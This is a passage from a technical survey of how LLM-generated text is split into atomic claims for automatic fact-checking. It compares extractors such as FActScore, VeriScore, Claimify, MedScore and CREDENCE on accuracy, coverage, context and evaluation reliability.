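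They explain the pattern as a trade-off between easier claims and additional errors. Let *A*(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. A whole text has complexity *k<sub>o</sub>* and its claims have a lower complexity, *k<sub>d</sub>*. One search introduces an error with probability *e<sub>r</sub>*, while splitting and searching for every claim introduce a larger combined error, *E*. Splitting then changes accuracy by

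$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1 - E) - A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$$

Suppose *e<sub>r</sub>* is 0.05 and *E* is 0.15. If a weak checker's accuracy rises from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.80 on small claims, its overall accuracy rises from 0.57 to 0.68. If a strong checker's accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.93, its overall accuracy falls from about 0.86 to 0.79. These figures are illustrative, because Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error rates.

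Their clearest evidence comes from texts of one to nine sentences, which they assembled from Bing Chat's answers. They told GPT-4o to split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences. Many prompts produce far more claims than that. The original *FActScore* prompt, for example, averaged 3.9 claims per Wikipedia claim in the table.

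Another of their experiments is less convincing. They lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the preceding sentences, and splitting then helped by at most one point. But they kept the original labels, so a text could be labelled "supported" even if an added sentence was unsupported. A checker that correctly rejected such a text would be marked wrong.

The mistakes also depended on the extractor. The *FActScore* prompt tended to split text too finely, producing repeated or ambiguous claims, while VeriScore tended to leave information out. When GPT-4o reviewed the claims for these errors and revised them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 with the *FActScore* prompt and from 67.3 to 68.3 with VeriScore. Both revised scores are higher than the 65.3 it reached on whole answers, so much of the harm came from errors in splitting rather than from splitting itself.

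Other studies also find that splitting claims does not always help. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, reports that GPT-4 performed almost the same when it judged atomic facts instead of whole claims, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of numerical claims, splitting claims into questions lowered accuracy because some questions drew the model towards side issues.

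The evidence available for each smaller claim also matters. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims raised F1 by about six points on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. The gain disappeared when each smaller claim came with the evidence for the whole claim instead. On another dataset, splitting without matching evidence lowered F1 by nearly seven points. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) proposes adjusting the splitting to each input, because a fixed rule may struggle when some texts contain many more facts than others.

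### Medical answers and lost conditions

Splitting is riskier when the truth of a statement depends on a condition, which is common in medical advice. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about what doctors may recommend if certain tests are rare or uncommon. The *FActScore* prompt extracted "The tests are rare", which the sentence doesn't state, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which omits the condition.

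MedScore's prompt keeps conditions in the claim and turns instructions into statements that a checker can look up. The paper compares this prompt with the FActScore prompt and VeriScore on 300 answers to patients' questions. Doctors wrote the answers on Reddit, and a Llama model expanded them with explanations and sympathetic remarks. GPT-4o judged every claim from its own knowledge.

| Extractor | Claims per answer | Answers with no claims | Factuality score |
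|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* prompt | 28.6 | 0% | 32.0% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 70.5% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 81.9% |

The same answers therefore look mostly false or mostly true depending on how a claim is defined. The low score reflects badly extracted claims more than medical errors. Two annotators inspected the claims from three answers and accepted only 14 of 75 from the *FActScore* prompt as valid, compared with 28 of 39 from MedScore and 9 of 10 from VeriScore. Many of the rejected claims described the conversation, such as "I spoke to your doctor". Three answers are a very small sample, but the differences are large.

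VeriScore's average is higher than MedScore's largely because it leaves out the 44 answers in which VeriScore found no claims. If those answers counted as zero, VeriScore's average would be about 70%, level with MedScore's. On a second set of medical answers, from Yahoo, MedScore's average was higher (81.7% against 78.0%).

The choice of judge also changed the results greatly. OpenBioLLM, an open model trained on medical text, scored the claims from the *FActScore* prompt at 84.3%, while GPT-4o scored them at 32.0%. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues found that OpenBioLLM accepted many claims that no evidence could confirm or refute. They advise against relying on any single score and recommend testing several extractors, judges and sources of evidence.

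### Checking the parts against the whole

Splitting a claim can lose context, but a checker can limit the loss by returning to the full claim before the final verdict. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tested this with a rigid scheme that divides every claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. The checker looks for evidence on each part that applies, then combines the results.

Splitting claims into parts worked worst on FEVER, whose claims are short and contain a single piece of information. Gemma 2 9B judged 88.7% of FEVER claims correctly when it saw them whole, but 61.1% when it judged them through their parts, a loss of 27.6 points. A part that is just a "when" or "where" doesn't specify what the evidence has to show. When the model then compared the evidence it had found with the full claim, accuracy recovered to 78.7%. Splitting reduced accuracy in ten of the twelve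 combinations of model and dataset, and across those ten, the extra comparison recovered 53.2% of the loss.

Accuracy was still usually lower than with direct judgement, but the split versions cited better evidence. When Gemma judged FEVER claims directly, the cited passage entailed the claim in 49.7% of "supported" verdicts, compared with 59.3% when it used splitting and the extra comparison. Splitting can therefore be useful to a reader who wants to inspect the evidence, even if it doesn't improve the verdicts.

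Dey and Collomosse blame the rigid categories rather than splitting in general. That is plausible, since a fixed form fits some claims poorly, but their main comparison lacks a less rigid splitting method that would test this explanation.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole and examines its parts only when the sentence is complicated. A model lists pairs of entities that the sentence connects, such as a person and a discovery, and a program joins the pairs into a network. If the network is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each link, using the full sentence as context. If the evidence doesn't settle some links, the checker writes a new claim about them with the necessary context and searches again.

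With GPT-4o-mini as the model, ElementCheck and VeriScore separated supported sentences from the rest about equally well on 2,468 sentences that both methods covered (balanced accuracy of 73.8% and 74.4%). When they also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from those with too little evidence, ElementCheck reached 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%. Keeping sentences whole, as ElementCheck does, therefore lowered accuracy only slightly on the first task and improved it on the second, although the two methods also differ in how they search.

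Much of the benefit seems to come from the extra search, which raised balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5% without the network rule. The search helped with complicated sentences but barely with simple ones. Adding the network rule reduced the share of sentences that needed the search from 58.6% to 21.4%, with no loss of accuracy. The rule may be little better than random selection, since in a separate test, choosing the same share of sentences at random for checking by parts was less than one point worse than choosing them by network.

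### Which comparisons hold up

A factuality score is most useful for comparing models that the same researchers scored in the same way. In the experiment by Wanner and colleagues, four of the seven extraction methods ranked the 12 models in the same order, and two others only swapped adjacent models. The seventh, PredPatt, moved GPT-4 from first place to third. The order was this stable partly because the models' scores varied widely, from about 13% to 56% under the main prompts. Models with closer scores could easily change places.

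Two models' factuality scores cannot be compared if they come from different extractors. Alpaca 7B scored 36.9% with the original *FActScore* prompt, higher than GPT-4's 35.6% with PredPatt. Comparing scores from two different prompts can also mislead, even if both prompts are reasonable. ChatGPT scored 52.1% with the instruction to split as much as possible, and GPT-4 scored 51.1% with the Russell-style examples, but GPT-4 scored higher whenever the same prompt was used to extract both models' claims.

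Scores from two papers are not necessarily comparable even when their methods have the same name. The paper that introduced FactGRPO used VeriScore and reported a biography precision of 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B before any training. Amatya and colleagues also used VeriScore and measured 35.8% for the same untrained model. This ten-point difference is larger than most of the changes they found when they trained the model with the five methods. None of the five clearly improved factuality on their common test. The table lists evaluation choices that changed the scores.

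| Change in the evaluation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Exclude claims that are irrelevant to the prompt | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general instructions, for models that write at length |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results | Precision falls by about 20 points for the same models, and their ranking changes |
| Set *K* in F1@K from a different group of models | F1@K can move by more than 10 points for identical responses |
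| Leave out responses with no claims instead of scoring them as zero | One model's precision on general instructions rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |
| Use a newly generated version of the test questions | Scores shift by about 19 points for the same model |

Even within one evaluation, small differences in score can be due to chance. Two runs of the same scoring procedure returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. Amatya and colleagues scored two models separately and found a gain of 2.7 points, which was within the variation they saw when they scored a single model twice. They then scored both models' answers to the same 190 questions in one session and again found a gain of 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.2, so the gain was unlikely to be due to chance.

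Using the same extractor for every model can still lower some models' scores more than others. Replacing the original prompt with PredPatt lowered GPT-4's score by 20 points but Alpaca 65B's by only 10. One likely reason is that PredPatt extracted claims less accurately from GPT-4's biographies, where the source sentences supported 83% of the extracted claims, compared with 94% for Alpaca 65B's.

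Precision also doesn't reflect how much a model wrote. The model trained with FAITH, another of the five methods, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4%, but its responses averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. Amatya and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating all methods the same way and reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside a score that takes relevance into account.

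## How can one tell whether the extracted claims are good?

The same medical answers looked mostly false with one extractor and mostly true with another, so a factuality score means little unless someone has also checked the extractor. Checking the extractor is separate from checking whether the claims are true, because a good extractor reproduces any errors in the response, and a list of true claims may still misrepresent what the response said.

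Microsoft's *Claimify*, an article about an extractor of that name, gives an example of a list of claims that looks fine at first glance but has several faults. GPT-4o wrote a short overview of problems in emerging markets, and a simple prompt turned it into 30 claims. Several are opinions ("Comprehensive strategies should consider food security"). The overview mentions forecasts of inflation above 300% in Argentina, but no claim includes them. One claim is that the U.N. found contaminated water in Derna, Libya, although the overview credits the U.N. with a different finding, that the water had made residents ill. Another compares Afghanistan's challenges with "those in Libya" without specifying which challenges.

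Metropolitansky and Larson, who developed Claimify, propose testing whether the source entails each claim, whether the claims cover the verifiable content and nothing else, and whether a claim lacks context that would change its verdict. *JointCQ* (2025) uses the same three criteria as yes-or-no filters on extracted claims.

### Entailment

For the first test, GPT-4o judges whether the source sentence entails the claim. It also reads the question and some surrounding text, so an extractor can replace "it" with a name without failing the test. The extractor may not add outside information, even if it is true.

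A statement about a group doesn't always entail the same claim about each member. For example, a sentence describing cars and trucks together as the largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation doesn't entail that cars alone are the largest source. Similarly, a report of what somebody said doesn't entail that it's true. A sentence about a podcast discussion of GitHub Copilot boosting programmers' productivity entails that the discussion took place, but not that Copilot has this effect.

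Metropolitansky and Larson first tried a ready-made model trained to recognise entailment. They compared it with their own labels for 80 claims, and it disagreed on 32 when it saw only the source sentence and on 12 when it also saw the context. GPT-4o disagreed on five, and in three of these it was too lenient. For example, it accepted a claim about "NASA's Curiosity rover", although the answer never linked the rover to NASA. Three lenient errors in 80 is a low rate, but it is higher than the share of the best extractors' claims that failed this test.

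### Coverage, element by element

Earlier tests of coverage mostly checked whether an extractor found any claim in each sentence that contains one. Metropolitansky and Larson use the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" to show why this is too coarse. Extractor A returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes". Extractor B returns one claim about the 50 stars and one about the 13 stripes. Both pass the test, although A's claims include the opinion and omit the numbers.

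They therefore have a model split the sentence into elements, label each one verifiable or unverifiable, and check whether the claims cover it.

| Element | Verifiable? | Extractor A | Extractor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag is iconic | No | Included (false positive) | Left out (true negative) |
| It has 50 stars | Yes | Missing (false negative) | Included (true positive) |
| It has 13 stripes | Yes | Missing (false negative) | Included (true positive) |

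An unverifiable element counts against the extractor only if a claim states it outright. Suppose a sentence says that survival rates tripled after a drug's approval and that this highlights the power of modern medicine. The claim that survival rates tripled may hint at the power of modern medicine, but an extractor can't avoid that. A verifiable element, however, counts as covered even if a claim only strongly implies it.

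The final score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for verifiable and unverifiable elements. An extractor that returns everything scores badly on the unverifiable elements, and one that returns almost nothing scores badly on the verifiable ones.

Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 806 of the model's coverage labels and disagreed with 25. In 24 of these, the model had marked an element as covered when the claims did not cover it. One such element was that gene therapy aims to treat genetic diseases by delivering corrected genes to the affected cells. The extractor had returned separate claims about the aim, the corrected genes and the cells, but none connected them. The definition of coverage treats a lost connection as a fault, but a model applying the definition can miss it.

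### Context that would change the verdict

Researchers usually test whether a claim is self-contained by having people read it on its own. Metropolitansky and Larson object that these judgements are subjective, and that people can mistake an incomplete claim for a complete one or the reverse. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but its meaning depends on its context, a podcast about electric vehicles. A claim that "the court" secured Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete because it doesn't name the court, but only one court fits the description.

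Microsoft proposes judging whether a claim includes enough context by checking whether the missing context would change the verdict. In its example, the extracted claim is that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers. A fact-checker would probably reject the claim, because the organization is known for reducing barriers. But the original sentence applied only to cases where member countries had broken their obligations, and with that condition the claim would probably pass.

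The test has three steps:

1. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as the question and response provide, or decides that nothing is missing. For John Smith, the full version names the podcast episode and its subject.
2. A program searches for evidence on the original claim and, separately, on the full version.
3. A model decides whether each version has support, and whether the evidence for the original claim also supports the full version.

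This gives seven possible outcomes. The last column shows how often each occurred for Claimify's claims when the program searched with Google.

| Original claim | Full version | Evidence found for the original claim | Acceptable? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | Same as the original | Not needed | Yes | 16.3% |
| Supported | Supported | Supports both | Yes | 47.6% |
| Supported | Supported | Supports only the original | No | 7.9% |
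| Supported | Not supported | Supports both | Yes | 5.8% |
| Supported | Not supported | Supports only the original | No | 6.5% |
| Not supported | Supported | Supports neither | No | 5.0% |
| Not supported | Not supported | Supports neither | Yes | 10.8% |

In the third row, the verdict is right but the reason may be wrong. An extractor might take the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search could then confirm this claim with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

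The fourth row shows a weakness of the test. The search on the original claim found evidence for the full version, but the search on the full version did not, so the verdicts differ because of the search and not because of missing context. Some cases in the fifth and sixth rows presumably have the same cause, so the test can count an unlucky search as an extractor error.

### How Claimify extracts claims

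Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and processes each sentence in three stages, each with its own prompt. The prompts also include up to five preceding sentences and, in the first stage, up to five following ones.

In the first stage, selection, the model checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable. It can reject the sentence, keep it unchanged, or rewrite it without the unverifiable part. For example, one sentence described an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. The model removed "mind blowing" and kept the number. It also rejects sentences that only introduce a list. Selection runs three times on each sentence, and the sentence moves to the next stage if at least two runs find verifiable content.

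Claimify next checks for ambiguity. A term such as "they" or "next year" may have an unclear reference, or the grammar may allow two readings. In "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", each company may have benefited in both fields or in only one. The model resolves the ambiguity if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning from the question and context. Otherwise Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. With GPT-4o, it excluded 3.2% of sentences for this reason.

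Refusing to extract claims from an ambiguous sentence avoids guesses, but it can discard a clear claim. In the overview of emerging markets, the sentence about contaminated water in Derna ends with "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify couldn't determine whether the U.N. had made this point or the writer had added it, so it dropped the whole sentence. But on either reading, the U.N. found that the water had made people ill, and a checker could have looked that up. In a sentence about Islamic calligraphy, the selection step had cut a similar closing remark and kept the rest.

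Claimify may also accept a claim that is missing a date, such as "The unemployment rate decreased in California", because no phrase in it has two meanings. But nobody can check the claim properly without knowing the period.

In the last stage, decomposition, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show readers which words are less certain. The prompt has ten worked examples, followed by some shorter illustrations of the brackets. One of these illustrations turns "Other agencies decreased their deficit" into a claim that they increased it. This is apparently a mistake, and it is risky because models tend to copy the examples in a prompt.

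Claimify's output for the overview also contains a doubtful inference. Claimify derived six claims from the sentence "Countries like Afghanistan and Sudan have experienced similar challenges to those of Libya", including "Sudan has experienced challenges related to contaminated water". Sudan's challenges could be similar to Libya's without including contaminated water, so a checker could attribute an error to the model that it didn't make.

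### Four extractors on the same answers

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, which splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. They used 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot on a wide range of topics. Three annotators, including one author of the paper, labelled whether each of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, and found that 63% did. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. The author resolved the remaining disagreements.

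GPT-4o ran all four extractors and also judged the results.

| | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested for entailment | 12,406 | 7,420 | 22,786 | 27,717 |
| Entailed by the source | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 89.1% |
| Verifiable elements covered | 87.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Unverifiable elements left out | 88.8% | 96.9% | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Macro F1 for elements | 83.7 | 62.5 | 57.3 | 56.2 |
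| Acceptable context, Google | 80.6% | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| Acceptable context, Bing | 80.5% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 78.6% |

The difference in entailment between Claimify and VeriScore is not statistically significant. DnD is clearly worse, with about 3,000 claims that do not follow from their source, compared with about 120 for Claimify.

The differences in coverage are much larger. SAFE captures as much verifiable content as Claimify, and DnD captures more, but neither has an instruction for sentences without claims, and both extract something from nearly every sentence. VeriScore misses 44% of the verifiable elements. Only Claimify does well at both capturing verifiable content and leaving out the rest.

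The methods differ little in how often missing context changes a claim's verdict. With Google, the verdict changed between the original claim and the full version (the fifth and sixth outcomes) for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 13.0% of DnD's, the highest figure. That is about one claim in eight whichever extractor one uses, though some of these changes must be due to chance in the search results.

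VeriScore's claims score much higher on self-containment when they are judged by reading. In Liu and colleagues' work on TriQua, two models judged 98.0% and 96.8% of VeriScore's claims from 200 GPT-4 answers to be self-contained. The comparison with VeriScore's 78–79% is loose because the texts differ, but it suggests that many claims that look complete still depend on missing context. The same models judged 97.0% and 95.7% of the claims to be entailed, which supports VeriScore's high entailment score in a test by other researchers. Liu and colleagues also inspected the claims and found that VeriScore sometimes adds context that isn't in the source.

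### Who decides what is verifiable

To find out which stages matter, Metropolitansky and Larson removed or weakened them one at a time.

| Version of Claimify | Entailed | Macro F1 for elements | Acceptable context, Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.0% | 83.7 | 80.5% |
| Without selection | 98.0% | 54.4 | 81.1% |
| Selection accepts or rejects sentences but doesn't rewrite them | 97.7% | 74.7 | 80.2% |
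| Without disambiguation | 98.3% | 75.9 | 80.9% |

Without selection, coverage falls below that of SAFE and DnD, even though the decomposition prompt also limits the model to "specific and verifiable" propositions and lists examples of sentences that have none. The model followed the definition of "verifiable" far better when it had to decide whether a sentence was verifiable before splitting it. The rewriting accounts for another nine points, because many sentences mix facts with opinion.

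Removing the disambiguation stage did not significantly change results on the context test, even though that stage is partly meant to add context. The decomposition stage may add the same context, or the test may be too noisy to detect the loss.

The fall to 54.4 also depends on which sentences the researchers counted as containing a factual claim. They adopted Ni and colleagues' definition of a fact, which is one sentence long and leaves many cases to be settled by examples. Even AFaCTA, the method Ni and colleagues built to apply that definition, agreed with the annotators on only 81.6% of sentences, compared with 91.8% for Claimify. AFaCTA accepted two fifths of the sentences in which the annotators saw no factual claim.

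Claimify had an advantage here because its selection prompt and the annotators' guidelines share many examples. Both list "Technological progress should be inclusive" as unverifiable, and both reduce a sentence about a partnership that "illustrates the power of innovation" to the existence of the partnership. The judge's prompt for labelling elements also includes nearly the same worked example as Claimify's decomposition prompt, about a sustainability leader whose organisation is called CleanTech. The coverage score therefore partly measures how closely an extractor follows this research team's idea of a verifiable statement. That idea isn't fully settled, since the guidelines exclude broad, generic statements but Claimify kept "Public health crises are a concern in emerging markets".

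Metropolitansky and Larson also left the sentences that Claimify refused out of the coverage test, so refusals did not lower its score. There were too few of these sentences to explain Claimify's 21-point lead over VeriScore with GPT-4o. The choice of model matters more, because the lead nearly disappears with the other models. Claimify scored 74.9 on coverage and VeriScore 74.8 with Mistral Large, and they scored 76.7 and 76.6 with DeepSeek-V3. All these results come from one set of answers. Claimify's lead over SAFE and DnD is more reliable, at about 20 points or more with every model.

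### Should claims also be atomic?

Metropolitansky and Larson do not test whether claims are atomic, because splitting has no natural stopping point and earlier studies had not found that smaller claims consistently make fact-checking more accurate. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) notes that this omission departs from other work, and its own framework penalises both redundant and missing claims.

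Without a test of claim size, however, an extractor could pass all three tests and never split anything. Take the claim "The Eiffel Tower is about 330 metres tall and has four levels open to visitors". Its source entails it, it covers both elements, and it needs no further context. But if the number of levels is wrong, the whole claim is false, and the response gets no credit for the correct height. Extraction is meant to prevent this. Metropolitansky and Larson evidently want small claims too, since they request the "simplest possible discrete units of information" in the decomposition prompt, but they don't measure whether Claimify produces them.

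Later work still scores atomicity. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, a model judges whether each claim makes exactly one checkable assertion. Three of the extractors scored only between 0.31 and 0.45.

*CREDENCE* makes atomicity its first requirement and uses grammar to decide where splitting should end. A program analyses the structure of each claim and flags it in any of three cases:

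- A conjunction joins two clauses that each have their own subject.
- The claim contains an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "because" or "if".
- It contains a relative clause with its own subject.

On 200 claims that people had also checked, 94.2% of the program's flags were right, and it found 89.5% of the real violations.

This rule sets a definite stopping point for splitting, but not always a sensible one. The claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban passes because it has only one clause, although it isn't atomic. The rule also flags claims that need their second clause. *CREDENCE* splits "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into one claim about the crash and one about the website. The result gets full marks for atomicity and for keeping names and numbers, but it loses the causal link. The rule would also flag the conditional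 forecast about the price of gold.

### What DecMetrics and CREDENCE measure

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposes three scores. Correctness is the share of claims that the original text entails, much like the entailment test. Completeness reverses the direction and estimates the probability that the claims, taken together, entail the original text. The third score, semantic entropy, rewards a large number of distinct claims. A model groups claims that entail one another, and the score is

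$$-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$$

where *P*(*C*) is the share of the claims in group *C*. With natural logarithms, four unrelated claims score about 1.39. If three of the four overlap, the score falls to 0.56. An extractor that returns the text unsplit gets 0, so this score catches the case that the three tests by Metropolitansky and Larson miss.

Semantic entropy has no upper limit, however, and nonsense can raise it. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest value in Huang's comparison, 2.62, but only 10.8% of its claims were correct, so the scores are useful only together. The scores come from an entailment model that Huang trained on artificial examples, many of which paired a text with a claim from an unrelated part of the data. The model was right on 99.1% of similar test examples but on only 72.0% of MultiNLI, a standard entailment dataset. It may therefore miss subtler faults, such as a dropped condition.

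Besides atomicity, *CREDENCE* measures how many of the sentence's names, dates and numbers appear in the claims, and how many claims nearly repeat another. None of these scores would catch an extractor that swapped the years of Einstein's theory and his Nobel Prize, since both years would still appear. A further score, Semantic-F1, compares the claims with reference claims by similarity of meaning. It can penalise good extraction because many references from Wikipedia begin with "She" or "He", and a claim that supplies the person's name matches them less well. This probably explains why Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower on these sentences than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

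Neither paper scores the same texts as Metropolitansky and Larson, so one can compare only what each set of measures would catch.

| Fault in the extracted claims | Metropolitansky and Larson | Huang | *CREDENCE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim the source doesn't entail | Entailment | Correctness | Only through low similarity to the references |
| A missing fact | Coverage | Completeness | Missing names or numbers; Semantic-F1 |
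| An opinion included as a claim | Coverage | Not a fault | Not a fault |
| Missing context | Change of verdict | No score | A pronoun can trigger a repair, but no score is based on it |
| Repeated claims | No score | Semantic entropy | Repetition rate |
| Two facts in one claim | No score | Semantic entropy | Atomicity, if each has its own clause |
| A lost causal link | Coverage | Completeness | Treated as correct splitting |

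All three penalise lost facts, but they differ in how they treat opinions. In the flag example, extractor B scores perfectly on Metropolitansky and Larson's measures. It should score lower on Huang's completeness measure, because claims about stars and stripes don't entail that the flag is iconic. An extractor tuned to one set of scores could therefore get worse on another.

It is also unclear whether higher scores lead to better fact-checking. Huang used the three scores as a reward to train a small extractor, which then did well on them. But seven existing checkers were all 0.1 to 6.6 points less accurate when they judged texts by the extractor's claims than when they judged the texts whole. This may be partly due to the strict rule that every claim needs support.

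*CREDENCE* reports the opposite result, with higher accuracy on all five datasets it tested. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on FEVER, whose claims are already short, and from 54.1% to 79.9% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Much of the SciFact improvement could come from stricter judging rather than better claims, because a claim was rejected if any part of it was refuted, and 124 of the 188 claims were false. A checker that rejected every claim would have scored 66%. The *FActScore* prompt, which *CREDENCE* criticises for splitting too much, reached 75.4% on the same dataset.

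Human preferences don't clearly show which measure is better either. Annotators chose between two lists of claims for the same text in 82 cases. Semantic-F1 favoured the list that most of them preferred in 45 cases, and an older measure based on shared words did so in 34, a difference that was not statistically significant.

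## Can a prompted model replace human annotators?

A prompted model can now do most of the claim extraction in factual prose, and most published tests measure this step. People still define what counts as a claim. Models often check the extraction as well, but researchers know how far to trust those checks only because people have repeated some of them.

### What human extraction costs

Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15–25 an hour to correct the claims that InstructGPT had drafted and check them against Wikipedia. Each biography cost about $4 and contained about 34 claims on average, so the two steps together cost roughly $12 per 100 claims. At $4 each, human annotation of the 6,500 texts that the researchers later scored automatically would have cost $26,000.

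Liu and colleagues wrote the units in RoSE themselves, without a model's draft. They produced about 21,800 units in 150 hours, or 145 an hour. At the freelancers' rates, this would have cost $10–17 per 100 units, excluding the scoring of summaries. They also had to learn the guidelines and proofread each other's units until they applied the rules in the same way. A new definition would require repeating much of that preparation.

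The same atomic fact can be written in several valid ways. In a preliminary test, several annotators wrote units for the same summaries, and the crowd workers who later matched those units agreed about equally well whichever annotator had written them. A model's list of units can therefore differ from a human's and still be usable, which makes the model's list hard to score.

### Comparing a model's claims with human units

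Chern and colleagues tested whether a prompt could reproduce this work. They took 100 reference summaries from RoSE, with 527 human-written units, and had three models extract claims from the summaries. For each extracted claim, they found the most similar human unit from the same summary and averaged the similarities:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\max_{j}\ \mathrm{Sim}(c_{s,i},\,u_{s,j})$$

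Here *N* is the number of summaries, *n<sub>s</sub>* is the number of claims the model extracted from summary *s*, *c<sub>s,i</sub>* is one of those claims, and *u<sub>s,j</sub>* is one of the human units. *Sim* measures how similar two texts are. One such measure, ROUGE-1, counts shared words, and another, BERTScore, uses a neural network to compare words by their meaning in context.

| Model | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BERTScore F1 |
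|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.739 | 0.876 | 0.786 | 0.718 |
| ChatGPT | 0.777 | 0.829 | 0.784 | 0.717 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.653 | 0.893 | 0.733 | 0.541 |

Chern and colleagues conclude that the claims the models extracted closely match the human annotators' units. For their other experiments, the researchers used ChatGPT because it was about as good as GPT-4 and cheaper. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, could process only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time.

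Precision and recall here seem to measure word overlap within each matched pair, not overlap between the lists of claims. If so, high recall with low precision means that Flan-T5's claims contained most of a unit's words plus many others, so the model probably split the summaries less finely.

The formula averages only over the claims a model returned, so missing a unit does not lower the model's score. An extractor that copied one human unit perfectly from each summary and ignored the rest would score 1.

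Word overlap also measures similarity in meaning poorly. Suppose the human unit is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". The incorrect claim "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" shares five of its six words and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.83, while the correct claim "The Eiffel Tower was inaugurated in 1889" gets 0.77. BERTScore should penalize "inaugurated" less, but it can still give a high score to a claim with one wrong digit.

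It is hard to say whether 0.78 is good, because the test has no second human list to compare with the first. Two careful annotators would score below 1 against each other, since they would word some facts differently, but the test can't show how far below.

The summaries were also easy to extract claims from. They are short, human-written and mostly factual, with about five units each, while the biographies in the study by Min and colleagues averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model. The summaries contain little advice or opinion, which a good extractor has to leave out. Both worked examples in the prompt also came from RoSE, so the models had seen the style of the units they had to match.

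The test covered only the definition of a claim used for question answering. Code needed no test, because each response was a single snippet. For arithmetic and references, ChatGPT extracted the claims and the researchers labelled them true or false, but they did not compare its claims with ones extracted by people. Such a comparison would have been useful for arithmetic, because in the glasses problem ChatGPT broke the prompt's rule against variables.

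### When raters see no difference

Another way to judge machine-made units is to use them in place of human ones. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written units with units from GPT-4 and from older programs that analyse the grammar or meaning of each sentence. The GPT-4 prompt was much simpler than the one by Chern and colleagues. It contained one worked example and an instruction to split the text into small sentences.

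Three of the researchers rated the units for ten reference summaries, and two of them then rated 20 more each. They judged whether the units were concise sentences, captured the facts and added nothing. The units written by humans and by GPT-4 did not differ significantly, and both were significantly better than the older programs' units.

The researchers then used each set of units to score machine-written summaries. A model trained to recognise entailment estimated how many of the units each summary contained, and the researchers compared these scores with human scores. The table gives the correlations for summaries of the same source, with the average length of the reference text in brackets.

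| Units | PyrXSum (21 words) | RealSumm (64 words) | TAC09 (387 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Whole sentences | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

Human-written units worked best on all three datasets, with the largest lead on the shortest texts. On the longest texts, splitting the reference into sentences worked slightly better than using GPT-4's units. The choice of unit mattered much less for ranking summarisation systems by their average scores, where the correlations were 0.95–0.99 for human-written units, 0.92–0.98 for GPT-4's and 0.93–0.97 for whole sentences. Someone who only wants to know which system is best may not need small units.

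Nawrath and colleagues warn that their ratings don't prove GPT-4's units are as good as human ones. They suspect that human units have some quality their raters didn't measure, and one of their examples suggests what it might be. In it, the football club West Ham is disappointed with a ruling that the terms of its stadium rental should be public. The human units include "The ruling is that their rental terms should be made public" and "West Ham will rent the Olympic Stadium from next season". GPT-4 wrote "Terms of their Olympic Stadium rental should be made public" and "Olympic Stadium rental starts next season". The first GPT-4 unit turns the ruling into an opinion, and neither names the tenant. The rating scale had only three levels, and a list with a few such faults could still get the top mark.

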